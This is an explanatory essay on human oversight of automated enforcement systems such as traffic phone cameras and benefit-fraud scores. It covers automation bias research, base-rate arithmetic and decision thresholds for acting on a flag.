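# Human oversight of automated enforcement when a classifier's score contradicts what people can see

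## What it means for a score to override what people can see

Automated enforcement uses software to detect rule breaches and start the penalty process. Road authorities use it to fine drivers who hold a phone, benefit agencies to stop payments they suspect are fraudulent, online platforms to remove posts, and police forces to pick out wanted people in a crowd. These systems usually rely on a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories using patterns found in earlier examples. The classifier gives each case a score, a number or label for how likely it is to be an offence. The operator sets a threshold, and a case whose score reaches it is called a flag. The system either acts on the flag immediately or sends it to a reviewer, a person who confirms or rejects it.

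A classifier uses limited input, such as one photograph or the text of one post. People can often see more of the same case or understand it better. Contrary evidence is anything a person can observe that counts against the score, and a reviewer's decision to depart from the score is an override. A score overrides what people can see when the system acts on it, for example by fining a driver or closing a complaint, although somebody could have seen that the score was wrong. Most operators include a human check to prevent this. How well it works depends on where it comes in the process and what the reviewer receives.

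### One case, from camera to appeal

Suppose that a driver passes a roadside camera with a dark leather wallet in her hand. The phone-detection cameras of Queensland, Australia, give a fairly complete picture of what would happen to her photograph, because the state's auditor published counts for each stage. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024, from 9 portable devices and 12 fixed lanes. (One photograph can give rise to two assessments, one for phones and one for seatbelts.)

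The camera determines what anyone can later learn from the picture. The driver knows what she is holding, but nobody asks her at this point. The classifier then scores the image, again without human review. The threshold cut the number of assessments by 98.7 per cent, leaving 2.7 million for human review. Evidence that contradicts the score can be permanently lost at this stage. In Victoria, the software deletes any image in which it detects no potential offence, according to the Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras*.

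The wallet resembles a phone, so the system keeps her photograph. To protect her privacy, it automatically crops out details that the programme treats as irrelevant. An employee of the company that runs the cameras then checks the image. In 2024, company staff passed on 137,000 potential offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review each one and decide whether to issue a fine. At least three people are therefore supposed to look at the wallet before any sanction follows. The office issued 114,000 fines that year, including some it later withdrew.

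If all three miss the wallet, the driver receives a notice and can contest it in court. She knows the most about what happened and has the strongest motive to study the picture, but she is the last to review it. The motoring site carsales reports that a man in New South Wales looked up the official images of his alleged phone and recognised his sunglasses case. He asked for a review and sent in photographs of the case, and the authority dropped the fine of roughly 400 Australian dollars. This anecdote is second-hand, but it illustrates how an appeal can bring in evidence (here, the object itself) that no earlier reviewer had.

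The order of the stages can also differ. *Οι έξυπνες κάμερες κυκλοφορίας δεν είναι και... τόσο έξυπνες* (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, 2026) reports that drivers in Athens receive an electronic notice and may object before the traffic police examine the material and confirm the offence. This shifts part of the checking onto the accused. One driver who objected went to the police to see his photograph, which showed him scratching his ear. Another had received a notice about a passenger without a seatbelt, but the photograph showed no passenger.

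### The two directions of conflict

In the wallet example, the score indicates an offence that people can see did not happen. A score can also miss an offence that people can see. Suppose a man posts his neighbour's address with the words "see you Friday, I'm bringing the shovel". Eleven users report the post as a threat. The text contains no insult or word for a weapon, so the classifier gives it a low score, and the platform's system closes all eleven reports without showing them to a moderator.

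Researchers call it a commission error when a person acts on a wrong automated cue, and an omission error when a person fails to act because the system gave no cue. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, despite available contrary evidence. In practice, they differ in who notices them. A wrong fine produces a notice, a photograph and an angry driver, but a wrongly closed report leaves little record, and the neighbour may never learn that anybody complained on his behalf.

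### Three situations that look alike from outside

A wrong sanction can go through despite a human check for three reasons. People tend to conclude that the reviewer trusted the machine too much, which is one of the three, but the other two have little to do with trust.

The evidence against a score may never reach a reviewer. No moderator receives the eleven reports, for example. Even when there is a reviewer, the evidence can be missing. A benefits officer who sees a risk category on screen, but not the employer's letter that explains the odd income figure, has nothing to weigh against the score. Privacy cropping could also remove evidence, such as the edge of the wallet, although the Queensland auditor describes no such case.

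In other cases, the reviewer has the evidence but does not look at it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records. Staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume.

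A reviewer may also see that the score is wrong and follow it anyway. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but the EDPS reports that local managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited changes for fear of scrutiny from above. An adviser in such an office could recognise that a job seeker was in the wrong category and still leave it unchanged. A reviewer under no pressure may do the same because they believe the software has detected something a person would miss.

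The research literature often doesn't distinguish between these situations. The EDPS, drawing on Cummings (2017), describes a tendency to "disregard or not search for contradictory information" once a computer has offered a solution. This description covers both people who saw the evidence and disregarded it and people who didn't search for it and may never know it exists.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a reviewer only glanced at an image or studied it and deferred to the software. In November 2023 Tim Hansen, a Dutch engineer who works on image-analysis software, received a fine of €380, plus €9 in costs, for using a phone while driving. News reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, describe how he looked up the photograph from Monocam, the police camera system, and found that he had been scratching his head with an empty hand. A person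 had nevertheless checked the photograph and validated the fine. Either explanation could apply here, and an agency could not tell which from a record of the final click. It would need to know what the screen displayed, whether the reviewer opened the image, and what the reviewer thought it showed.

Each failure needs a different remedy. Where evidence is missing, as when an officer's screen omits the letter, longer review times will not help, and the operator has to change what the system collects and passes on. Where reviewers do not look, the operator needs to address the workload, the targets and the layout of the task, since more authority will not help much if staff have four seconds per photograph. Where reviewers look and defer, the operator needs to address their authority, their training and how the score enters their judgement. A fuller screen will not help an adviser whose manager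 forbids overrides.

### How often the score is wrong

One person can call a system accurate while another calls it mostly wrong, and both can be right because they are using different fractions. The table shows 1,000 invented cases for a phone-detection camera.

| | Phone in hand | No phone in hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the case | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| System does not flag it | 2 | 931 | 933 |
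| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all checked cases that are offences, is 20/1,000, or 2 per cent. The false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that the system flags, is 49/980, or 5 per cent. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is 49/67, or about 73 per cent.

A reviewer who hears that the software "wrongly flags only 5 per cent of innocent drivers" may infer that a given flag is 95 per cent certain. In this example it is right about 27 per cent of the time. The gap arises because innocent drivers outnumber offenders by 49 to 1, so that a small share of a very large group outweighs nearly all of a tiny one. If b is the base rate, f the false positive rate and d the share of real offences that the system flags (here 18/20), then:

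false discovery rate = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d·b]

At a base rate of 20 per cent, the same classifier would flag 180 offenders and 40 innocent drivers, and the false discovery rate would fall to about 18 per cent. A classifier that performs tolerably in a trial with many offenders can therefore produce mostly wrong flags on an ordinary road.

Human review changes the result less than one might expect. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong flags that reviewers reject. Suppose reviewers reject 42 of the 49 wrong flags, a catch rate of 86 per cent, and confirm all 18 correct ones. They then issue 25 fines, of which 7 are wrong, so the false discovery rate among sanctions is still 28 per cent. The two missed offences are among the 933 cases that no reviewer opens.

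Published counts from real systems rarely give these rates directly. Company staff in Queensland sent on only about 5 per cent of the assessments they reviewed, but this does not imply a false discovery rate of 95 per cent, because reviewers also reject pictures that are too unclear to prove anything. The Queensland Audit Office adds that the large volume of reviews lets people check more of the software's output while its accuracy improves.

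The figures from Athens need similar care. *В Греции камеры с ИИ штрафовали пустые сиденья за неиспользование ремней безопасности*, on the news site Point.md, relays Greek media reports that the cameras generated about 13,000 flags in April and May 2026. Staff managed to review 5,500 and upheld 400, which suggests that 93 per cent of the reviewed flags were wrong. However, 3,800 of the rejections were of speeding notices based on average speed, a method that had no basis in Greek law. Of the other 1,700 flags, reviewers rejected 1,300, or about 76 per cent. LiFO's *«Έξυπνες κάμερες»* (2026) gives the same two counts of rejections but attributes all 1,300 to phone use, while Point.md also includes seatbelt and similar offences.

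The Greek government instead reports 2,453 confirmed fines from late March to the end of May and 420 appeals, of which 52 succeeded. These totals are hard to reconcile with the 400 upheld flags. The 12 per cent success rate covers only drivers who appealed, so it leaves out those who paid a wrong fine to be rid of it.

### Approving a sanction and monitoring a system

Operators commonly promise "a human in the loop", which can mean two different jobs. A person may have to approve each sanction before the system issues it, or may watch a system that issues sanctions by itself and step in when something looks wrong. The second job is usually called "on the loop".

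Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the loop metaphor obscures the point and instead propose a causal test, which is to remove the person and see whether decisions still come out. The person was a "gate" if decisions stop, and a "switch" if they continue, meaning the person could redirect the process but wasn't needed for it to run. An established scale of automation places a computer that acts if a human approves at level 5, and one that gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6. These adjacent levels lead to opposite outcomes when nobody reviews the flags. If 500 flags are unread on a Friday evening, none of the 500 drivers has a fine under an approval rule, but all of them have one under a veto rule by the time the window closes.

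When a flag is wrong, requiring approval is therefore the safer default, because a reviewer's neglect does not by itself lead to punishment. Whether it offers more protection than that is contested. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping, or approval without real examination, as the number of cases rises. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every case is part of the machinery and oversees nothing, and that a monitor who is well prepared and able to intervene may protect people better. They seem right about perfunctory approval, but that is hardly a reason to remove the approval requirement, which still determines what happens to cases nobody has had time to read.

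Approval has a more basic limitation when the score is low but people can see a violation. An approver receives only the cases the system proposes to punish, so the post about the shovel never reaches them. Someone has to look beyond the flagged cases to find it, for example by sampling cases with low scores or reading reports the system has closed. The same person can do both jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, treats them as roles rather than individuals and gives the example of a radiologist who overrides a wrong result and also reports the pattern behind it. A reviewer of traffic photographs could likewise reject the flag on a wallet and tell whoever sets the threshold that wallets keep being flagged.

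Timing limits what a monitor can do for the person affected by a decision. Baum and Laux distinguish monitors who can intervene before a decision takes effect from those who review logs days or weeks later. The later review can improve the system's future decisions, but a driver who has already paid gets her money back only if somebody reopens her case.

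## Why people follow a score that the evidence contradicts

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied why people overlook evidence against an automated cue, or notice the evidence but follow the cue anyway. Their best-known experiments involve pilots, students and doctors rather than staff who confirm fines, so how well a result applies to enforcement depends on how closely the experimental task resembles a reviewer's.

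### The cockpit experiments

Cockpits suit this kind of research because pilots can check a computer's advice against their instruments. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, although the instruments contradicted this advice. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75 per cent of the pilots followed it, while 25 per cent made the same error with a traditional checklist. They give no sample size, so the direction of the difference deserves more weight than the exact figures. Some pilots shut down the wrong engine without any prompting from a computer, so an agency that blamed automation bias for every wrongly confirmed fine would exaggerate its effect.

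Six years later, in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of aircraft with computerised displays simulated flights in which they could make both commission and omission errors. Varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this came from an analysis after the fact, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. When pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A reviewer's sincere account of what a photograph showed is therefore weak evidence that they examined it.

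Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer's help with people who did it alone. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or get them wrong, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

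Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65 per cent), and almost a quarter followed all six.

Students who had the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An agency could therefore truthfully report that software had made its staff more accurate, even though they had become much worse at the cases the software got wrong. Many students stopped watching for events the aid was supposed to flag, although they could see every gauge. The omission figures apply most directly to people who monitor a system and wait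 for alerts, such as officers who rely on a camera to pick wanted people out of a crowd.

### Saved effort and excess trust

Researchers have two main explanations for this behaviour, which Jovchevski and colleagues call the cognitive-heuristic account and the overtrust account. In the first, people avoid mental work where they can and let an alert, or the absence of one, replace their own search. In the second, people trust the machine more than its performance warrants.

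The NASA report contains evidence for both explanations. The students thought the aid was right just over 81 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Exaggerated faith in computers does not easily explain why they relied on a machine they underrated. However, students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate also followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.59). The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.66, for the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, but handing over responsibility is also a way to save effort.

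Skitka tried to separate the explanations by removing the effort of checking the gauges. In three further studies, 200 students read about a conflict between a computer and a set of gauges. In the first, the computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Participants chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the case, each stating how often the computer and the gauges were right. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01 in this study, −0.01 in a similar one about a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear plant, so participants had no general preference for the computer. In the engine study, they mostly followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking and discounting them.

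This conclusion is reasonable for the simulator but is harder to apply to a review desk, where nobody tells reviewers that their own eyes are right 80 per cent of the time. The averages in the engine study also hid two clusters of answers, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. A review team with the same split would look neutral on average, but the outcome for a particular driver would depend on who reviewed the file.

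In the car and nuclear studies, participants also often preferred to act when one source recommended action and the other recommended none, especially if acting was safe or doing nothing was dangerous. For example, they would stop the car in a safe neighbourhood even when only the less reliable source recommended it. A flag is also a call for action, so some apparent deference to a score could be a preference for acting. However, the participants were taking precautions against a breakdown or a radiation leak, whereas a reviewer who confirms a fine is penalising somebody else.

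### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to divide automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, a person follows the automated cue without consulting available contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person has taken in the evidence and still follows the cue. This involves deference, which means treating a judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

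Both forms require that the person could realistically have used the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction with proper effort, and they exclude cases in which workload or design makes this unreasonably hard. On this definition, a benefits officer who follows the score does not show automation bias if the screen omits the employer's letter or if fifty more cases are due by noon.

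An experiment by Lyell et al. (2017) illustrates the weak form. In it, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice from the system increased commission errors by 65.8 per cent and omission errors by 33.3 per cent compared with no advice. Students made more commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

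Rosbach et al. (2025) offer a closer parallel to the review of photographs. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases. In the other 38, or 7 per cent of all assisted estimates, the expert abandoned a correct answer.

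The 7 per cent rate is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right and there was no error to catch. Someone facing a wrong flag would want to know how often experts gave in when the AI was wrong; the catch rate measures how often they didn't. The share who gave in must be higher than 7 per cent unless the AI was wrong every time.

One could object that the pathologists were not biased, because deferring to the software would be rational if they were unsure of their own estimates and had good experience with it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The scoring system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows its training data contain too few people with this kind of income, yet he defers because the system has usually been right.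 His low confidence does not excuse him, since he had a specific reason to distrust the score in this case.

The reply works for the loan officer, but it is less convincing for the pathologists, who may not have known where the AI was weak. Of their 67 switches, 29 were improvements, so switching did only slightly more harm than good. In practice, reviewers need to know which kinds of case the software handles badly. Like the loan officer, a traffic reviewer who has heard that the system often mistakes wallets for phones has no good reason to defer to it when they see a wallet.

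Jovchevski and colleagues find clearer support for the strong form in a trust game run by Klingbeil et al. (2024). Players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6 per cent of the control group cooperated, compared with 44 per cent of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The players who followed the AI-labelled advice acted against their own judgment, although the stakes in a game are much lower than in stopping somebody's benefits.

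### What each explanation predicts will help

If people follow a score to save effort, making the score easier to check should help, for example by putting the contrary evidence next to it. If they trust the software too much, they have to learn when it fails. Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools, "reflection machines" and "defeaters", that interrupt users and prompt them to reconsider.

Skitka tested several simpler measures on 144 students in the same flight simulator. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's directives, told another that they had to, and taught a third about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

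Instructing people to verify, prompting them on screen and adding a second person made no significant difference. This is roughly what one would expect if effort is the problem, because a reminder does not make checking easier. Teaching people about the errors did not affect omissions. It reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, which means participants still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives.

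The result for pairs is relevant to Queensland, where two people at the revenue office review each potential offence, but it doesn't show that the second review is useless. Skitka's pairs worked on the same task together, and the "co-pilot" also had a sheet of multiplication problems to solve. Reviewers who judge a photograph separately, without knowing each other's answer, have less opportunity to leave the checking to their colleague.

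Training about errors can also backfire. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, participants trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many mistakes as they had. An explanation can make an error seem like an understandable exception. Skitka's training may have helped because it was about the mistakes that people make with automation.

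### Conditions that make the bias worse

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias and identified conditions that affect its strength. In Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, the bias grows when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and when it gives users no information about its confidence in each case. The bias also depends on how people share accountability, how critical they think the events are, their workload, the time available and individual differences.

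Many enforcement systems could easily meet the first two conditions. The prompt "Issue fine?" recommends an action, whereas marking the driver's hand and asking the reviewer what is in it supports analysis. When every flag in the queue looks the same, the reviewer cannot tell a score that barely reached the threshold from one far above it.

Accountability can make people more or less likely to check a score. The pilots who felt responsible for their performance checked more, but a reviewer who expects blame only for overrides has a reason to check less. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this lowered the professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since the judges did not trust the tool. The Polish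 employment advisers whose managers discouraged changes were in a similar position.

In a review of omission errors with alerting systems, Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance". They argue that it suggests a single cause and leads organisations to favour training or new procedures, which do not address every way such errors arise. For instance, a person might miss a case the system had not marked because the alerts drew their attention elsewhere on the screen, regardless of how much they trusted the software.

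### Evidence that people resist the score

Other research documents the opposite tendency, which Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) named algorithm aversion. People tend to avoid or discount an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still performs better than the human alternative. Reviewers who reject many wrong flags may therefore begin to reject correct ones as well.

The most encouraging result for enforcement comes from a child-welfare hotline, where De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined how call screeners responded when software displayed a wrongly calculated risk score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They were handling real reports and probably had information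 from the calls that the score did not reflect. However, they may still have followed many wrong scores, since the finding is only that they followed them less often than correct ones.

Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that the human monitors in their experiment were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. People therefore do not reliably notice when a machine is wrong, and they need evidence in the case that shows the error.

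In three studies with 2,854 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice. This conflicts with the trust game, in which only the AI label had an effect, but people could still defer to algorithms far too often. A reviewer who accepts four out of five wrong recommendations from software, and just as many from a colleague, would show no special preference for the software, but the drivers would still be wrongly fined.

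Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found, though not in every study, that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person, a pattern they call selective adherence. In enforcement, human reviewers could therefore correct wrong flags for some groups and let them stand for others. The overall share of wrong flags caught could look respectable even if reviewers caught few of those against people they already suspect. Albright's (2019) study of bail decisions in Kentucky points to a similar problem with overrides. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

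Even experts who give a score too little weight can misuse it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

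The second mistake matters for photographs because the classifier and the reviewer use the same image. Suppose a blurred picture shows a dark rectangle near the driver's ear, and both the classifier and the reviewer take it for a phone. The reviewer may feel that the phone has been confirmed twice, but both judgements depend on the same rectangle, so their agreement adds less than it seems to. Even a reviewer who is sceptical of software in general could become too certain whenever the score matches a first impression.

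### Greek teachers and American admissions officers

Two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The student deserved an 8 in the harsh version and a 2 in the lenient version. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI grader and asked each teacher what mark the work deserved.

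In the harsh version, teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. In the lenient version they found no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

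The label explains only part of the teachers' error. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points from the fair mark, and the average teacher was still 1.4 to 1.9 points away, whichever source they believed had given the 5. Every version of the experiment included a prior mark, so it cannot show how much of this error came from seeing one.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to the AI grader's perceived competence, which they measured after the teachers had given their marks. They also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and their colleagues are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that technically minded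 staff make safer reviewers.

The harsh version resembles a wrong flag because the automated result is too severe and the evidence against it is easy to see. Unlike in enforcement, each teacher saw only one exercise in an online survey. They had no queue or manager, and their answers could not harm a student.

Lee and colleagues studied real decisions on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were similarly accurate overall but put 73 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out an effect much larger than one point. An effect of one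 point would still matter, because only about 5 per cent of applicants were admitted, but the officers clearly did not copy the score into their decisions.

This result is weak evidence of how people treat a wrong score, because neither model was known to be worse for a given applicant and many of the differences were small. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the officers may have ignored the score or used it while discounting small variations, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

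The admissions office is also a poor model for enforcement. Its officers read essays and recommendation letters, and used the score mainly to decide which applications to read early. No applicant advanced or was eliminated because of the score alone. In a fine or fraud system, every file in the reviewer's queue has usually been flagged already, so the reviewer has no unflagged cases for comparison.

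### Why the results differ

Part of the split comes from how easily people can see the contrary evidence. The students in Skitka's simulator had to look away from a moving target to read a gauge, and they followed most of the wrong directives. When she described the computer and the gauges side by side, the preference for the computer disappeared. A benefits officer who has to open three other systems is in a position closer to the students', while a reviewer with a sharp photograph is closer to the side-by-side comparison. However, the Greek teachers' evidence was about as plain as it could be, which is a reason not to expect too much from visibility.

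The reviewer's own knowledge of the case also matters. Hotline screeners and admissions officers had sources that the software lacked, so they had grounds to disagree with it. General experience is a less dependable safeguard. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Dratsch et al. (2023) in which wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them. In the 1998 study, the more experienced pilots made more omission errors. A traffic reviewer may have judged 100,000 photographs and still know nothing about a particular driver beyond what the camera recorded, which makes the job much more like the pathologists' task than the screeners'.

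The effect of workload is harder to assess, because many early experiments gave people several things to do at once. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in single tasks too, such as interpreting heart traces. Among Rosbach's pathologists, time pressure did not make experts give up a correct estimate more often, but it made the resulting errors considerably larger. Shorter queues alone are therefore unlikely to stop reviewers from deferring to a score. They would help most where reviewers now have only a few seconds per case, which is too little time to open a letter or a second photograph.

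## Deciding what a fraud score may set off on its own

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the system does before anybody reads the file. When a claim gets a high fraud score, a benefit agency can take no action, put the claim in a queue for a reviewer, ask the claimant for documents, hold the next payment for a few days, or demand money back with a penalty. Each step harms an honest claimant more than the one before. Claimants may never learn that their file was in a queue, but they will notice if a payment they need for rent doesn't arrive. To choose a step, the agency needs to know how likely it is that a flagged claim is fraudulent, and how likely that should be to justify the step.

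### How likely fraud is after a flag

Suppose an agency scores 100,000 claims, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent. The classifier flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. Of the 5,850 flagged claims, 900 are fraudulent, so a flagged claim has a 15.4 per cent chance of being fraudulent.

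Working in odds gives the same answer and makes it easier to add more evidence. Before scoring, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. A flag is 18 times as likely for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent). Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by 18 gives 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is a probability of 15.4 per cent.

Suppose a caseworker finds an employer's letter that explains the odd income figure, and phones the employer to verify it. If such a letter is 50 times as likely for an honest claim as for a fraudulent one, the odds of fraud fall to 2 to 550, or about 0.4 per cent. That is lower than the 1 per cent probability before the classifier scored the claim. Evidence only 18 times as likely for an honest claim would have just cancelled the flag's effect, returning the probability to 1 per cent.

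Weaker evidence should not clear the claim. Suppose the caseworker has no letter, only the impression that the claimant sounded sincere on the phone, and that honest claimants are twice as likely as fraudulent ones to sound this way. The probability of fraud falls from 15.4 to 8.3 per cent, which is still eight times the base rate and a good reason to keep investigating. The impression matters even less when the alert is stronger evidence of fraud. If the claim shares a bank account with forty others, and this is 1,000 times more likely when a claim is fraudulent, the probability of fraud is 91 per cent before the phone call and 83 per cent after it. The shared account may have an innocent explanation, such as a hostel that receives payments for its residents, but the caseworker would need evidence of this beyond the claimant's manner on the phone.

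Multiplying in this way is valid only if flagged honest claims are as likely to produce the new evidence as other honest claims, and flagged fraudulent claims are as likely to produce it as other fraudulent ones. A reviewer's opinion often doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a reviewer who can't see the score finds 80 per cent of fraudulent claims and 20 per cent of honest ones suspicious. If those rates also hold among flagged claims, the reviewer's suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of fraud from 15.4 to 42 per cent.

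Suppose the same reviewer sees the score first and now finds 98 per cent of the fraudulent flagged claims suspicious, along with 96 per cent of the honest ones. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, so the probability of fraud stays below 16 per cent. The reviewer's finding mostly repeats the score, although the file appears to contain two findings against the claimant.

### How likely fraud should be before the agency acts

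Let p be the probability of fraud, W the cost of acting wrongly against an honest claimant, and M the cost of missing a fraud. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)W, and the expected cost of leaving the claim alone is pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

p > W / (W + M)

The table applies this to a claim where missing a fraud would cost $3,000. The first three costs are invented. The last assumes that an honest claimant must repay $3,000 plus a penalty of four times that amount, the highest rate Michigan charged in the cases described below.

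| Action | Cost when the claimant is honest | Probability of fraud needed |
|---|---|---|
| Place in a review queue | $40 | 1.3% |
| Request for documents | $100 | 3.2% |
| Ten-day hold on payment | $600 | 16.7% |
| Repayment demand with penalty | $15,000 | 83.3% |

At 15.4 per cent, a flag justifies the queue and the request but falls just short of justifying the hold. An unscored claim, at 1 per cent, justifies none of the four actions. If the cost of a missed fraud rose to $4,000, the requirement for the hold would fall to 13 per cent and a flag would justify it. The result for the penalty is much less sensitive to that cost, because a flag alone would justify the penalty only if a missed fraud cost more than $82,500.

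These figures make the milder actions look better than they are, because a place in a queue saves nothing unless the reviewer finds the fraud. They also depend on what the agency counts as a cost. An official could argue that M should be higher because unpunished fraud encourages more fraud. Missed cases can be expensive. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that the state paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, though ineligible claims are not necessarily fraudulent. But the $15,000 also leaves out the consequences of a demand the claimant cannot pay, such as bankruptcy.

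Even a correctly calculated probability does not prove that a particular person committed fraud. If an agency punished everyone with an 83.3 per cent probability of fraud, one in six of them would be honest. The agency also has to check that its score is a probability, because a classifier may score a claim 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 when only 15 per cent of claims with that score are fraudulent.

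### What a score can justify at each step

American unemployment insurance has official rules that work much like this ladder. They cover cross-matches, in which a state compares its claims with another database, such as the National Directory of New Hires, a federal register of people who have started jobs. A "hit" may mean that someone is working while claiming benefits. A hit doesn't have to involve a classifier, but it raises the same question of what an agency may do before anyone has checked it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), which the department still lists as active, sets out the main requirements.

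**No action.** A low score can justify leaving a claim alone when there is no other reason to look at it. In the example above, the 94,150 unflagged claims include 100 fraudulent ones, about 0.1 per cent. A low score should not be enough to close a case opened for another reason, such as a credible tip with documents. The department expects states to gather the relevant facts after an outside tip, just as they do after a computer match.

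A score alone is enough to give a claim **a place in the review queue**, provided that payments continue while the claim waits. Otherwise, queueing the claim amounts to a payment hold with no end date. The agency also has to decide which flags to read first. In separate guidance on fraud controls, the U.S. Department of Labor warns states that adding a new tool or cross-match should not be their only action, and expects them to consider how they will prioritise investigations.

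A flag can justify asking a claimant for documents, but the claimant needs to know what the request is about. An honest person can respond to "Our records show wages from this employer in March" but not to "your claim is high risk." The department requires states to tell claimants about any conflict between their account and other information, and to let them rebut it.

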